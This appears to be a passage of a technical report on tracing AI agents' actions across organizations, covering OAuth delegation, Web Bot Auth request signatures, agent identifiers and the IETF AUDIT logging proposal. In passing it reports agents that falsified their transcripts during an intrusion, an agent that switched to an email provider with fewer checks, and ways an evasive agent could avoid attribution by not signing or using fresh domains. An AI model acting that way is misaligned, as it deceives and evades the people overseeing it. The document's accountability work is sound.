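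Forty copies of Dana's agent would have the same model fingerprint, but each could have its own DID, and the delegation would then connect that copy to Dana. A service that had never heard of Dana's employer could check the signatures, but it would still have to establish whose keys they were, which is Reece's second problem. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid DIDs at almost no cost. They list as contributions a formal model, the framework and three security theorems. The theorems depend on the paper's assumptions and cannot show whether ordinary services would adopt the system.

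| Design | What its developers built or tested | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated delegation | No measurements in Zhou and Zhang's description | Linking users, agents and permissions through identity protocols |
| Agent Identity Protocol | Two implementations, speed tests and 600 attack attempts | Wide use by independent companies |
| DIDs with delegation | Three theorems about a formal model | Acceptance of the credentials by services |

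### Status of the standards

Token exchange is the only finished standard among the documents that describe how to pass a chain. Anyone may submit an IETF draft, so a draft's existence doesn't mean the IETF supports it. Drafts last at most six months unless their authors renew them.

| Document | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Standard since January 2020 |
| Identity chaining, version 17 | Approved, and awaiting publication in late October 2026 |
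| Identity assertion grant, version 4 | Working-group draft in late October 2026, due to expire on 22 November unless renewed |
| Actor profile (McGuinness) | Individual draft of 30 April 2026, due to expire on 1 November unless renewed |
| Actor chains (Prasad and colleagues) | Individual draft of 15 June 2026, due to expire on 17 December unless renewed |
| Transaction tokens for agents | Draft when Prakash reviewed it in 2026 |
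| WIMSE architecture | Draft, at version 8 when Reece cited it in August 2026 |
| Cross-organizational delegation, version 2 | Individual draft of August 2026, valid until 4 March 2027 |

Identity chaining has advanced furthest. The IETF's steering group has approved it, and Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) describes the approval as one of the summer's three significant milestones for agents that work across organizations. The IETF's page for the draft by Schwenkschuster and colleagues lists it as a future Proposed Standard, the same level as token exchange. Publication will give companies a stable way to pass on Dana's identity, but including the agent's identity will remain optional.

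In November 2026, IETF participants were still discussing what an agent's identifier should identify. At a meeting in San Francisco, the OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session that examined the assumptions behind OAuth client IDs. Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the standards community has not always distinguished clearly between a piece of software and one running instance of it. Subagents make this harder, since it isn't obvious what a service needs to know about a helper that another agent has just created. Flanagan reports no decision, and until the groups settle the question, a company that wants run 4471 to appear in another company's log has to arrange it privately with that company.

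Flanagan also warns that more detailed identifiers can expose the people behind agents. If someone used an agent to look for a new job or manage an illness, services that received the same identifier could combine their data about that person. The company could reduce this risk by sending each service a different random ID in place of Dana's name and the run number. The email service would then save an ID that revealed neither, and an investigator could still trace the key as long as Dana's employer kept the list matching each ID to a person and a run.

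## Signed requests and agent identifiers

An OAuth grant helps the email service only if the service already trusts Dana's employer or its login provider. Signed web requests don't require that existing trust. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address it controls, and its agents sign their requests with the matching private key. Any service can fetch the public key and check a signature. A valid signature links the request to that address, but doesn't identify which running copy of the agent sent it or for whom.

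### A signed sign-up request

HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), an internet standard published in February 2024, is a general method for signing chosen parts of a web request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) adapts it for bots and agents in a scheme known as Web Bot Auth.

Suppose Dana's employer signs its agents' requests, and the reporting agent fills in the email service's sign-up form. In the draft's current format, the request might look like this. The values are invented and shortened, and a real `Signature-Agent` address would begin with "https".

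```
POST /signup
Host: email-service.example
Content-Digest: sha-256=:9fKd...:
Signature-Agent: sig1="agents.example-co.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
                 "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1")
                 ;created=1772442520
                 ;expires=1772442580
                 ;nonce="Zt81..."
                 ;keyid="kP3x..."
                 ;tag="web-bot-auth"
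Signature: sig1=:mQ7c...:

email=reports@example-co.example&plan=free
```

The quoted names in parentheses list the parts of the request that the signature covers. The signature also covers the values that follow them.

| Part | Purpose | Required by the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| `@authority` | The service that should receive the request | Yes, or the full web address instead |
| `@method`, `@path` | The type of request and the page, here the sign-up form | No |
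| `content-digest` | A hash of what the agent entered in the form | No |
| `signature-agent` | The address where the operator publishes its keys | Yes |
| `created`, `expires` | The signing time (09:08:40 on 2 March) and the expiry, a minute later | Yes, with a recommended maximum of 24 hours |
| `nonce` | A random value for this request only | No |
| `keyid` | A fingerprint of the public key | Yes |
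| `tag` | A label for Web Bot Auth signatures | Yes |

The email service checks the request as follows:

1. It fetches the key directory, a list of public keys at a fixed location under the `Signature-Agent` address, or uses a recent copy.
2. It finds the key whose fingerprint matches `keyid`.
3. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature with that key.
4. It confirms that the signature has not expired.
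5. It hashes the form's contents and compares the result with `Content-Digest`.

A service that does the second step carelessly could attribute someone else's request to an innocent company. Suppose a stranger publishes a key at his own address, and the email service saves a copy. He then signs a request with that key but enters the employer's address. If the service searched its saved keys by fingerprint alone, it would find the stranger's key, accept the signature and record the employer as the sender. The employer couldn't detect this, because the service never contacted its address. Meunier and Major therefore require services to look up the address and the key together.

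A check can also be inconclusive, for example when the operator's website is down. Meunier and Major advise services to record such a request as unverified, since a failed fetch is not evidence that the signature is false.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with a private key signed the listed parts of the request, and that whoever controls the `Signature-Agent` address had published the matching public key. To link that address to a company, an investigator still has to find out who owns the domain, which is easy for chatgpt.com but may be hard for a domain registered last week.

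How much the signature shows about the sign-up depends on which parts of the request it covers. If it covered only the required parts, anyone who saw the request could attach the same signature to a different request to the email service until the signature expired. In August 2025, Willison captured a signed request from ChatGPT's agent. The signature was valid for an hour and covered the site, method, path and `Signature-Agent` address, but not the request's contents. If the agent had been filling in a sign-up form, the signature would not have covered the email address the agent entered.

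The signature doesn't necessarily identify the agent instance. Meunier and Major recommend a separate key for each automated client, but they don't specify whether two running copies of one agent count as separate clients. Forty copies of Dana's reporting agent could therefore share one key. An operator could create a new key for every run, but services would have to fetch the directory again each time, and they may reject directories with too many keys.

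The operator can solve this in its own records by saving each signature beside the run number. A nonce makes the signature different for each request. The email service can later send the signature to Dana's employer, which looks it up and finds run 4471. This works like saving the hash of a GitHub token, except that the signature identifies a single request.

The signature also doesn't identify Dana. Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to individual people, because websites could use them for tracking. The lack of a personal identity matters more when the operator serves the public. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it. A signature from ChatGPT's agent therefore identifies OpenAI, and only OpenAI's records can show which customer gave the agent its task.

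Signatures don't show whether anyone authorized the sign-up, even when two companies sign. Suppose Dana's agent used a remote browser run by another company. The agent could sign its request, and the browser could add a second signature that covers the first. This would show that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent had authorized the browser to act for it. Meunier and Major leave delegation to a future specification.

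All of this assumes the private key stayed private. If an agent can read the key, it can copy it into a script or leave it where other agents find it, as happened with the signing key for OpenAI's Artifactory server. A gateway that signs outgoing requests without giving agents the key would be safer. The draft has no way to revoke a stolen key. The operator can remove it from the directory, but services may accept it until their saved copies of the directory expire, which takes up to a day in the draft's sample directory.

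### What the email service has to save

Suppose somebody complains about the account in March 2027. By then the signature will have expired, and the employer may have replaced the key. The email service can use the signature only if it saved the following at sign-up:

- the signed parts of the request and the three signature headers
- the public key, not just its fingerprint
- the address it fetched the key from, and when
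- the time the request arrived and the result of the check

The fingerprint can confirm a key but can't be used to recover it, so a service that wants to check a signature later also needs the key itself. Willison's request, for example, dates from 4 August 2025. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* reproduces OpenAI's key directory, in which the key with the same fingerprint expires on 8 August. Operators are supposed to remove expired keys, so a service that had kept only the request might have been unable to check its signature a week later. In this case, anyone could still copy the key from Castle's blog post.

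The blog post also illustrates a weakness in the email service's own copy of a key. When the service fetches the key, the encrypted connection assures it that the key came from the employer's domain, but the service can't prove this to a court or another company if the employer denies having published the key. Copies saved by independent parties would help settle the dispute.

To recheck the content hash, an investigator needs the form exactly as the agent submitted it, but a service shouldn't store readable passwords. The service could collect the password in a second request and save only the first.

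Many websites also pay another company to filter their traffic, and that company may check the signature before the request reaches the website. The email service might then receive only a pass or fail result, or the name of a known bot. Meunier and Major ask these companies not to remove the signature headers, so the service can usually save them, but someone has to set it up to do so.

The service should keep these records as long as the account exists, because the script's later requests carry only an API key.

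### Who signs and who checks

OpenAI signs every request from one of its browsers and gives chatgpt.com as the `Signature-Agent` address, according to its *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which host websites or filter their traffic, check these signatures automatically. But at launch the browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments, so it left few accounts to trace. The page covers only this browser, and an agent that sends requests from a command line would need another way to sign them.

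Google is still experimenting with Web Bot Auth, and its *Changelog* dates the documentation to 4 May 2026. Google says in *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* that it signs some of the requests from Google-Agent, the name its user-triggered agents use to identify themselves to websites. An unsigned request under that name therefore isn't necessarily fake.

RFC 9421 is finished, but Web Bot Auth is not. The IETF approved the working group's charter in October 2025, and the group was due to submit a standard for signing by the end of April 2026. It adopted Meunier and Major's draft as a group document only on 1 September, according to the IETF's history of the draft. The draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless Meunier and Major renew it. In July, the IETF scheduled equal meeting time for this proposal and a separate one on anonymous bot authentication, which would be much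 less useful for attribution.

The charter in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* limits the work to websites meant for people. It includes AI agents that use these sites on someone's behalf, but excludes APIs and the authentication of end users. If Dana's agent opened the account through the sign-up page and created the API key through the service's API, the planned standard would cover only the sign-up. The email service could still use RFC 9421 for the key creation request, but the two companies would have to agree on the details.

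### Identifiers that say more

An address and a key give an investigator a starting point, but not necessarily a person to contact. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a card that publicly describes each agent and can include its name, purpose and contact addresses. A service could send complaints to those addresses. However, the fields are optional, and the agent's operator fills them in. A valid card shows only that whoever controls the card's web address published it.

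Chan and colleagues made a broader case for identifiers in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), arguing that without them an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident or whom to ask to shut a system down. They proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier and making information about that instance available to those who deal with it. For Dana's agent, the identifier would belong to run 4471 rather than to the reporting agent in general.

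A later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, places identifiers within a larger set of systems outside the agents themselves. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) summarizes these systems as ways to attribute actions to agents or their principals, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. Its companion report on agents includes "traceable identity" among its ten principles. The principle aims to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorization.

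The principle divides the work among several parties:

| Party | Main duties | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provide verifiable information about the model's origin and abilities, and signal major changes | Show which model the agent ran on |
| Agent developer | Build the systems that issue credentials and carry proof of who authorized the agent | Let the agent prove that it acts for Dana |
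| Deployer | Set identity rules and manage credentials as agents and models change | Her employer issues, renews and withdraws the agent's credentials |
| Cloud platform | Tie credentials to a trusted environment | Make a stolen credential useless elsewhere |

These duties would help a lot with the operator's side of an investigation, but none of them applies to the outside service. The email service could receive a perfect credential and save none of it. A separate principle from Bengio and colleagues makes whoever runs the orchestration layer (the software that coordinates several agents) responsible for keeping audit records consistent across organizations. In Dana's case that is her employer, which has no control over the email service's log.

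The principle also concerns the credentials that agents carry rather than those they create. It calls for time-limited credentials that an agent cannot transfer. The script's long-lived API key meets neither condition. Bengio and colleagues ask organizations to decide what happens to credentials when an agent outlives the user session that authorized it, but they don't discuss keys that outlive the agent.

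According to Bengio and colleagues, a Chinese standards committee is also developing identifiers for both an agent's software package and its running instances. A 2026 guide from China's internet regulator calls for a central platform where anyone checking an agent could look up its developer and how it is deployed. Such a platform could show which company is behind an agent, but only the instance identifier would distinguish one of Dana's forty copies from another.

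### Approval tied to one transaction

Payment schemes can go further by attaching the principal's consent to the purchase. The principal signs a mandate stating what the agent may buy, and the mandate accompanies the purchase. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe one such design in *Provable Authority*. They are executives of ChainIT, the company behind the design, so their account of its strengths calls for some caution.

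The system computes a hash from the details of a payment, including the payer, recipient, amount, currency and period of validity. After a person approves the hash, the system issues a credential that works once, for that payment only. If the agent changes the recipient or the amount, the hash changes and the approval no longer matches. An agent can also make routine payments without asking each time, under a recorded grant that sets the purpose, recipients and spending limits. A new recipient or a larger amount requires a person's approval.

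Blackburn and colleagues point out that an agent can produce a valid signature while acting outside the purpose it was given. The same is true of Web Bot Auth, where the employer's signature on the sign-up request would be valid whether Dana wanted an email account, had never thought of one, or had forbidden one.

Dana could approve a sign-up in the same way. Her mandate might permit one free account at the email service, under the company's address, with one key for sending the weekly report. If the service saved the mandate with the account, an investigator could later read her name and what she had agreed to.

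But an account stays in use after it is created, whereas a payment is usually over once the money has moved, so the mandate would not show who used the key in June. Banks and payment networks can also refuse a payment that lacks the right approval. Only the service can refuse an agent's free sign-up, and it may prefer more customers to better records. If Dana had approved "whatever the report needs" in advance, the record would identify her but would not establish that she wanted an account.

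### Agents that don't sign

An agent that wants to avoid attribution can leave out the signature, and its request will then look like any other visitor's. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest clients that want websites to recognize them, and they warn that a missing signature doesn't indicate whether the sender is a person or a program. An evasive agent could also register a new domain, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. The IETF charter excludes techniques for detecting bots that don't take part.

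Signing may still be useful for misbehaving agents, because the agent doesn't have to be the one that decides to sign. OpenAI's browser signs every request, whatever the agent is trying to do. The agent that entered the Medicare portal had been asked to research spending on medicines, and its operator had no reason to conceal where it came from. If OpenAI had signed the agent's requests and the portal had logged the signatures, Services Australia could have identified OpenAI from its own logs once it noticed the activity. Signing would have been harder to apply in the Hugging Face intrusion, because the agents worked partly from another company's sandbox, and a signing gateway at OpenAI would not have handled their traffic from there.

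Under the draft, a website can reject an unsigned sign-up request and ask the sender to try again with a signature. But ordinary browsers don't produce these signatures, so requiring them would shut out nearly everyone who fills in the form by hand. The website would need a second route for people, perhaps a phone number or a payment card, which would reduce their privacy and exclude those who have neither. An agent that can rent a phone number could also use this route, while one that can't may go to another service, as the Mythos 5 agent did when it found an email provider with fewer checks.

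Limiting unsigned accounts would do less harm than refusing them. The email service could let them send 20 messages a day and make them wait a week for an API key. Most people would hardly notice, but an agent that needs a working key within twenty minutes would have a reason to sign. However, signing must actually benefit the agent. Arcjet's *User agent strings to HTTP signatures* gives the example of a site that lets agents read its documentation but not sign up. If a site applies that rule only to agents that identify themselves, agents have a reason not to do so.

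Signing is technically easy for a small operator, which needs a domain, a key and a page listing the key. Getting services to trust an unfamiliar domain is harder. *Registry* (Guerreiro, Meunier and Kirazci, 2025) proposes curated lists of signing agents, and services would have to trust whoever maintains them. Four large companies that filter web traffic already recognize OpenAI's browser by name. A two-person firm might have to apply to each of them, and if many services accepted only listed agents, those companies would in effect decide whose agents could open accounts.

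Under its IETF charter, the working group must avoid such bottlenecks and deal with the effects on the openness of the web. Each service could judge an address by its own experience, giving every new one a low limit and raising it after a few months without complaints. A small operator would then have to wait but wouldn't need anyone's permission. However, an operator trying to evade the limits could use a dozen domains and wait the same few months for all of them.

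## The AUDIT proposal for joining records across organizations

Even if the email service saves the signature on the sign-up request, somebody still has to match it to run 4471 in the employer's records. AWS and GitHub hold records of other activity from the same twenty minutes under their own identifiers. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face joined their records using credentials, a hostname and a storage account that the agents happened to leave behind. AUDIT, a proposal to the IETF, would instead give all of a task's records a common identifier from the start.

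Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT) is a proposal by Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson, a network equipment maker, and Henk Birkholz of Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute. Their paper, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), proposes that each organization record its own part of a task in a shared format. Each request would also carry a few identifiers so that an investigator could join the records later. AUDIT is designed for investigating what agents did, and leaves stopping them in the act to other systems.

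### The gap between logs

The draft illustrates the problem with a flight booking. A user asks her agent for a cheap ticket. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. All three organizations may have accurate logs, but unless she can connect those logs, she won't know whose agent departed from her request or whom to ask for a refund.

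The first problem listed in Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposed working group charter is the difficulty of attributing an action to a specific user, agent instance or delegation. The charter adds that organizations have no interoperable way to exchange or verify such information (reproduced in Birkholz, 2026, *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*). *AI Identity: Standards, Gaps, and Research Directions* (April 2026) likewise found that no standard makes three organizations' logs consistent or lets an investigator cross-reference them.

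### Four kinds of record

The draft defines four types of record:

| Record | What it covers | Example from Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals | Dana asks for a weekly report |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, and its limits | The reporting agent hands the email sign-up to a subagent |
| Action | A call to a tool or service | The subagent requests an API key |
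| Authorization transition | A change in what someone may do | The employer's login system lets the subagent create keys |

An investigator can replay the authorization records to find out what an agent was allowed to do at any moment. This matters when permissions change during a task, for example because a person approves an extra step.

The draft is inconsistent about who writes the action record. In one passage, the agent writes it and the service writes a separate "service record", which is missing from the draft's list of record types. In another, the record should come from the point where the action took effect and be based on the request received there, not on the agent's report of it. For attribution, the employer and the service should each write an action record, because the employer knows which run made the request and the service knows what it created.

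### Following an API key through the design

When the subagent asks the email service for a key, its request could carry the headers below. The names are candidates from the draft, and the values are invented.

```
Audit-Trace-ID:          trace-77b0
Audit-Parent-ID:         act-12
Audit-Actor:             signup-helper-4471
Audit-On-Behalf-Of:      dana
Audit-Delegation-Chain:  dana, report-agent/run-4471, signup-helper-4471
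```

Kühlewind and Birkholz call this information the audit context. The trace ID stays the same for the whole task, and the parent ID points to the previous record. Engineers already use a similar web standard, W3C Trace Context, to follow a request through several programs, but it has no fields for identity, delegation or permissions. The audit context could also be carried in an OAuth token instead of in the headers.

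The email service creates the key and writes its own record, copying the context from the request:

```
{
  "event_id": "svc-903",
  "trace_id": "trace-77b0",
  "parent_id": "act-12",
  "timestamp": "2026-03-02T09:08:52Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "signup-helper-4471" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "dana" },
  "action": {
    "type": "api_call",
    "target": "email-service",
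    "operation": "create_api_key"
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["dana", "report-agent/run-4471",
                       "signup-helper-4471"]
}
```

This follows the draft's sample action record, in which an agent adds an event to a calendar. The sample gives the operation but has no field for the new event's ID. An investigator who started with `key-20c7` therefore couldn't find the email service's record by searching for that key. The service would have to add the key's ID, as CloudTrail does in `responseElements`. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe their field names as placeholders, so a later version could easily add a field for the ID.

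With that field added, the two organizations would hold these records:

| Record | Kept by | Parent | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| `int-01` | Employer | None | Dana asks for a weekly report |
| `del-07` | Employer | `int-01` | Run 4471 hands the sign-up to the subagent |
| `act-12` | Employer | `del-07` | The subagent requests an API key |
| `svc-903` | Email service | `act-12` | The service creates `key-20c7` |

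To trace the key to Dana, an investigator would:

1. Search the email service's records for `key-20c7` and find `svc-903`.
2. Work out which company the agent belongs to. The draft ties each agent's identifier to a trust domain, which is the set of systems under one organization's control.
3. Ask that company for its records with the ID `trace-77b0`.
4. Follow the parent IDs from `svc-903` back to `int-01`.
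5. Compare `act-12` with `svc-903`, which describe the same request from two sides.

No central system does the matching. The draft lists a common search interface for investigators as possible future work, so for now the third step would be an email or a phone call.

The grant ID in an OAuth token can also connect two companies' records, but only for one grant, while a trace ID could cover the whole run. If AWS and GitHub also logged `trace-77b0`, the employer could search each service for that ID and find the bucket, the cloud user, the deploy key and the email account. This would give it the list it needs for revocation without a separate search for each credential.

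However, the trace ID doesn't stay with the key, just as an OAuth token doesn't. The agent could have written the ID into the script, but someone who copied the key could leave the ID out, so the email service would still have to keep the record of the key's creation.

### Attestation

Attestation is evidence about a record's origin. In its simplest form, the program that writes a record also signs it, which shows only that somebody with the program's key made the claim. Remote attestation goes further by having the computer produce signed evidence of which software it is running and in what configuration. A separate verifier compares this evidence with the expected values, and the company can then attach the verifier's result to the record.

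If somebody modified the employer's agent platform so that it logged the wrong run numbers, remote attestation could reveal that the platform wasn't running the approved software. It would not detect a bug in the approved software that had the same effect. When a company has no attestation evidence, the draft suggests recording that it is missing, so that an investigator knows how far to trust the record.

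### Receipts from a transparency log

A company can alter its own records after an incident. To make this detectable, the draft uses a transparency log, which is a list that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to change or remove old ones unnoticed. It would work roughly as follows for the employer's record of the API key:

1. The employer's auditing service signs a statement containing a hash of `act-12`.
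2. It sends the statement to the transparency log, preferably one that another organization runs.
3. The log adds the statement and returns a receipt, which proves the statement's place in the list.
4. In August, the investigator hashes the copy of `act-12` that the employer gives her and compares the result with the registered hash.

If someone at the employer had changed 4471 to 4417 in July, the hashes would differ. A matching hash shows that the record existed in that form when the employer registered it, but not that it was true. The employer could also have changed the record between the action and the registration. The draft calls for registration before a record leaves the systems where the agent works, or as soon as the network allows.

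Whoever runs the log could also be dishonest, so companies that worry about this can register the same record with several logs. The draft requires registration only for "consequential" records, a term it doesn't define. An operator that treated creating a key as routine might not register it, and would then have no receipt for the record that attribution depends on most.

### From the first draft to the November meeting

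Kühlewind and Birkholz announced their first draft in May and asked for comments within days, because the IETF's deadline for requesting meeting sessions was that Friday.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 May | Kühlewind and Birkholz submit the first draft |
| 22 May | Kühlewind requests a session aimed at forming a working group |
| 6 July | The IETF declines the request |
| 7 September | Kühlewind and Birkholz publish the second version |
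| 14 to 20 November | The IETF's meeting in San Francisco includes an AUDIT session |

In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) expected about 100 people to attend and listed Pam Dingle of Microsoft as a third supporter. Kühlewind's request was refused two weeks before sessions began at the IETF's July meeting in Vienna, and the request's history gives no reason.

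The November session was a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to discuss a subject that doesn't yet have a working group. The IETF scheduled 90 minutes, including half an hour for open discussion of the scope and charter, and ruled out presentations of particular solutions. Three speakers had five minutes each to present a use case. Warren Kumari's use case, enterprise cloud provisioning, was the closest of the three to Dana's bucket.

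The agenda doesn't record whether the participants supported a new group. Unless the IETF approves a charter, AUDIT remains the work of two individuals. The current draft expires on 11 March 2027 unless they renew it.

### Overlap with other groups

In one of the first comments in May, Thomas Fossati of Linaro, a software engineering company, saw "quite a lot of overlap" with at least four IETF groups: OAuth, WIMSE, and the groups responsible for remote attestation and transparency logs. He called this both good and bad, and advised Kühlewind and Birkholz to show those groups the proposal. Birkholz forwarded the charter to the attestation group. Kühlewind and Birkholz wrote to the OAuth group that their work would probably depend on the OAuth group's work.

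In the draft, AUDIT would combine existing methods rather than replace them. According to Kühlewind's request, the only entirely new part would be a data model for the records. The rest would be an extra web header, rules for using attestation and transparency logs, and possibly an addition to OAuth tokens.

This is a reasonable reply to the charge of duplication, but AUDIT then has the same gaps as the work it builds on. For example, it relies on the OAuth token for the signed delegation chain, and current OAuth drafts mostly leave the agent's name optional. The unsigned chain in the audit context could still contain the name, but the AUDIT draft doesn't yet specify what an investigator should do when the two chains differ.

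### Requests that use cookies or API keys

Sweeney (2026), an engineer building a product for delegating credentials to agents, asked what happens when a service doesn't use OAuth. He described a consumer whose agent shops at many online stores, some of which recognize it only by a session cookie. He wanted the charter to include a form of receipt that works without OAuth, and guidance on delegation chains in which some steps use cookies, API keys or other credentials.

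Kühlewind replied that combining delegation chains was out of scope. She agreed that other ways of authorizing requests were worth considering and thought the architecture should work with them too.

The AUDIT proposal can probably support API keys, but only partly. Dana's agent could send the audit headers with a request that uses an API key, and the email service could log them. But no login system would have signed the names in those headers, so the service would have to trust the agent to report them correctly. The employer could add an HTTP message signature covering the headers, which would at least tie them to its domain. A chain that started with an OAuth token and continued with an API key would still have no standard form.

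### When a record is false

Kühlewind and Birkholz assume that nobody can trust the agent. They rely partly on separate organizations writing separate records, so a false record should conflict with another. If the employer's records showed that the subagent had only read a help page, the email service's record of a new key would contradict them.

This check works less well for names, which matter most for attribution. The email service can record for itself that a request for a key arrived at 09:08:52, but it copies `report-agent/run-4471` from the headers, so the name's accuracy depends on the employer alone. If the employer's platform had sent 4417 by mistake, both companies' records would contain 4417, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

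Receipts don't help if a record was false when the company registered it. Some agents in the Hugging Face intrusion falsified their transcripts as they worked, and a transparency log would have preserved the false versions. An independent recorder, which the draft calls for, would have been a better safeguard. But the draft also lets the system that hosts an agent act as its recorder if the company uses a transparency log. The log protects the record from later changes, but an agent that controls what goes into the record could still falsify it.

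The draft acknowledges that it has no solution if everyone involved colludes, and it reports no implementation. In May, Kühlewind listed only logging frameworks such as OpenTelemetry as open-source projects that implement the work, and qualified them with "potentially".

### When a record is missing

The proposal doesn't require the email service to keep a record or share it. According to the draft, the proposal can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened. The charter excludes auditing policies and compliance frameworks, and the draft leaves advice on how long to keep records to a later document.

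The design would at least make some gaps visible. If the email service's record points to `act-12` and the employer can't produce a record with that ID, the investigator knows what is missing and who should have it. A receipt could also show that the employer once registered the record, but a receipt that contains only a hash can't restore the record if it was deleted. And if the email service ignores the audit headers and logs only its own account number, the investigator has no pointer to the employer's record.

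The draft describes how two agents could send their records to each other's storage over their existing connection. The booking agency would then have a copy of the records from the user's agent, and could produce them even if that agent's operator had deleted its own. This wouldn't help Dana's employer with the email service, because an ordinary sign-up form has no agent on the other side to receive the records.

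Laws could require records where the standard doesn't. The draft cites SOX, a US law on corporate financial reporting, and PSD2, the EU's payment services directive, as rules that require companies to be able to attribute transactions. A free email account is unlikely to fall under either.

The US standards agency NIST is still gathering views on what agents need. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that a February concept paper drew about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached. NIST is starting with basic requirements, such as how to identify an agent, distinguish it from a person and establish who delegated the task. The article also says the market has ideas for delivering and tracing evidence but has yet to settle what evidence to require, and when.

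### Identifiers that follow a person

A trace ID that lets an investigator connect the bucket, the deploy key and the email account also lets the three services connect them. This matters little for a sales report but more for a private task. Flanagan gives the example of a woman who asks an agent to find a cheap flight to a job interview. The flight must suit her medical condition, and her employer must not find out. Visits to airline websites would reveal only that she wanted to travel, but her instructions to the agent also reveal her aims and limits. No company involved needs to know all of them. Flanagan adds that a service can often check an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

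Kühlewind and Birkholz largely concede the point. The audit context would show an outside service roughly how large a task is, how its steps fit together, and who took part earlier, at least by pseudonym. They note that companies already use similar tracing data to profile accounts, and that attackers use it for reconnaissance.

The draft suggests several protections, each of which changes what an investigator needs later:

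| What the email service receives | Can it link the run to GitHub's records? | What an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| The same trace ID as every other service | Yes | The services' records |
| A trace ID used only with this service | Not by the ID | The employer's list of matching IDs |
| A trace ID encrypted for a chosen auditor | Not if the encrypted text differs for each service | The auditor's key |
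| A random ID in place of the delegation chain | Yes, if the trace ID is still shared | The employer's records of who was in the chain |

Transparency logs need protection as well, because more people may be able to read them than took part in the original conversation. The draft would let a company register only a hash of the text and keep the text private. The entry would still show that something happened at a certain time. If the text is short and predictable, someone could guess it, hash the guess and compare the result with the entry, unless the company added a random value before hashing.

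The draft reports no tests of these protections, and it takes the separate IDs and the random replacement from other unfinished drafts. A different trace ID for each service is probably the best choice for Dana's employer, as long as the employer keeps the list. If the employer is under investigation or has lost the list, an ID encrypted for an outside auditor would be more useful. But the companies would have to agree on an auditor before anything went wrong, and the draft doesn't explain how a company would do that with a service it has never dealt with.
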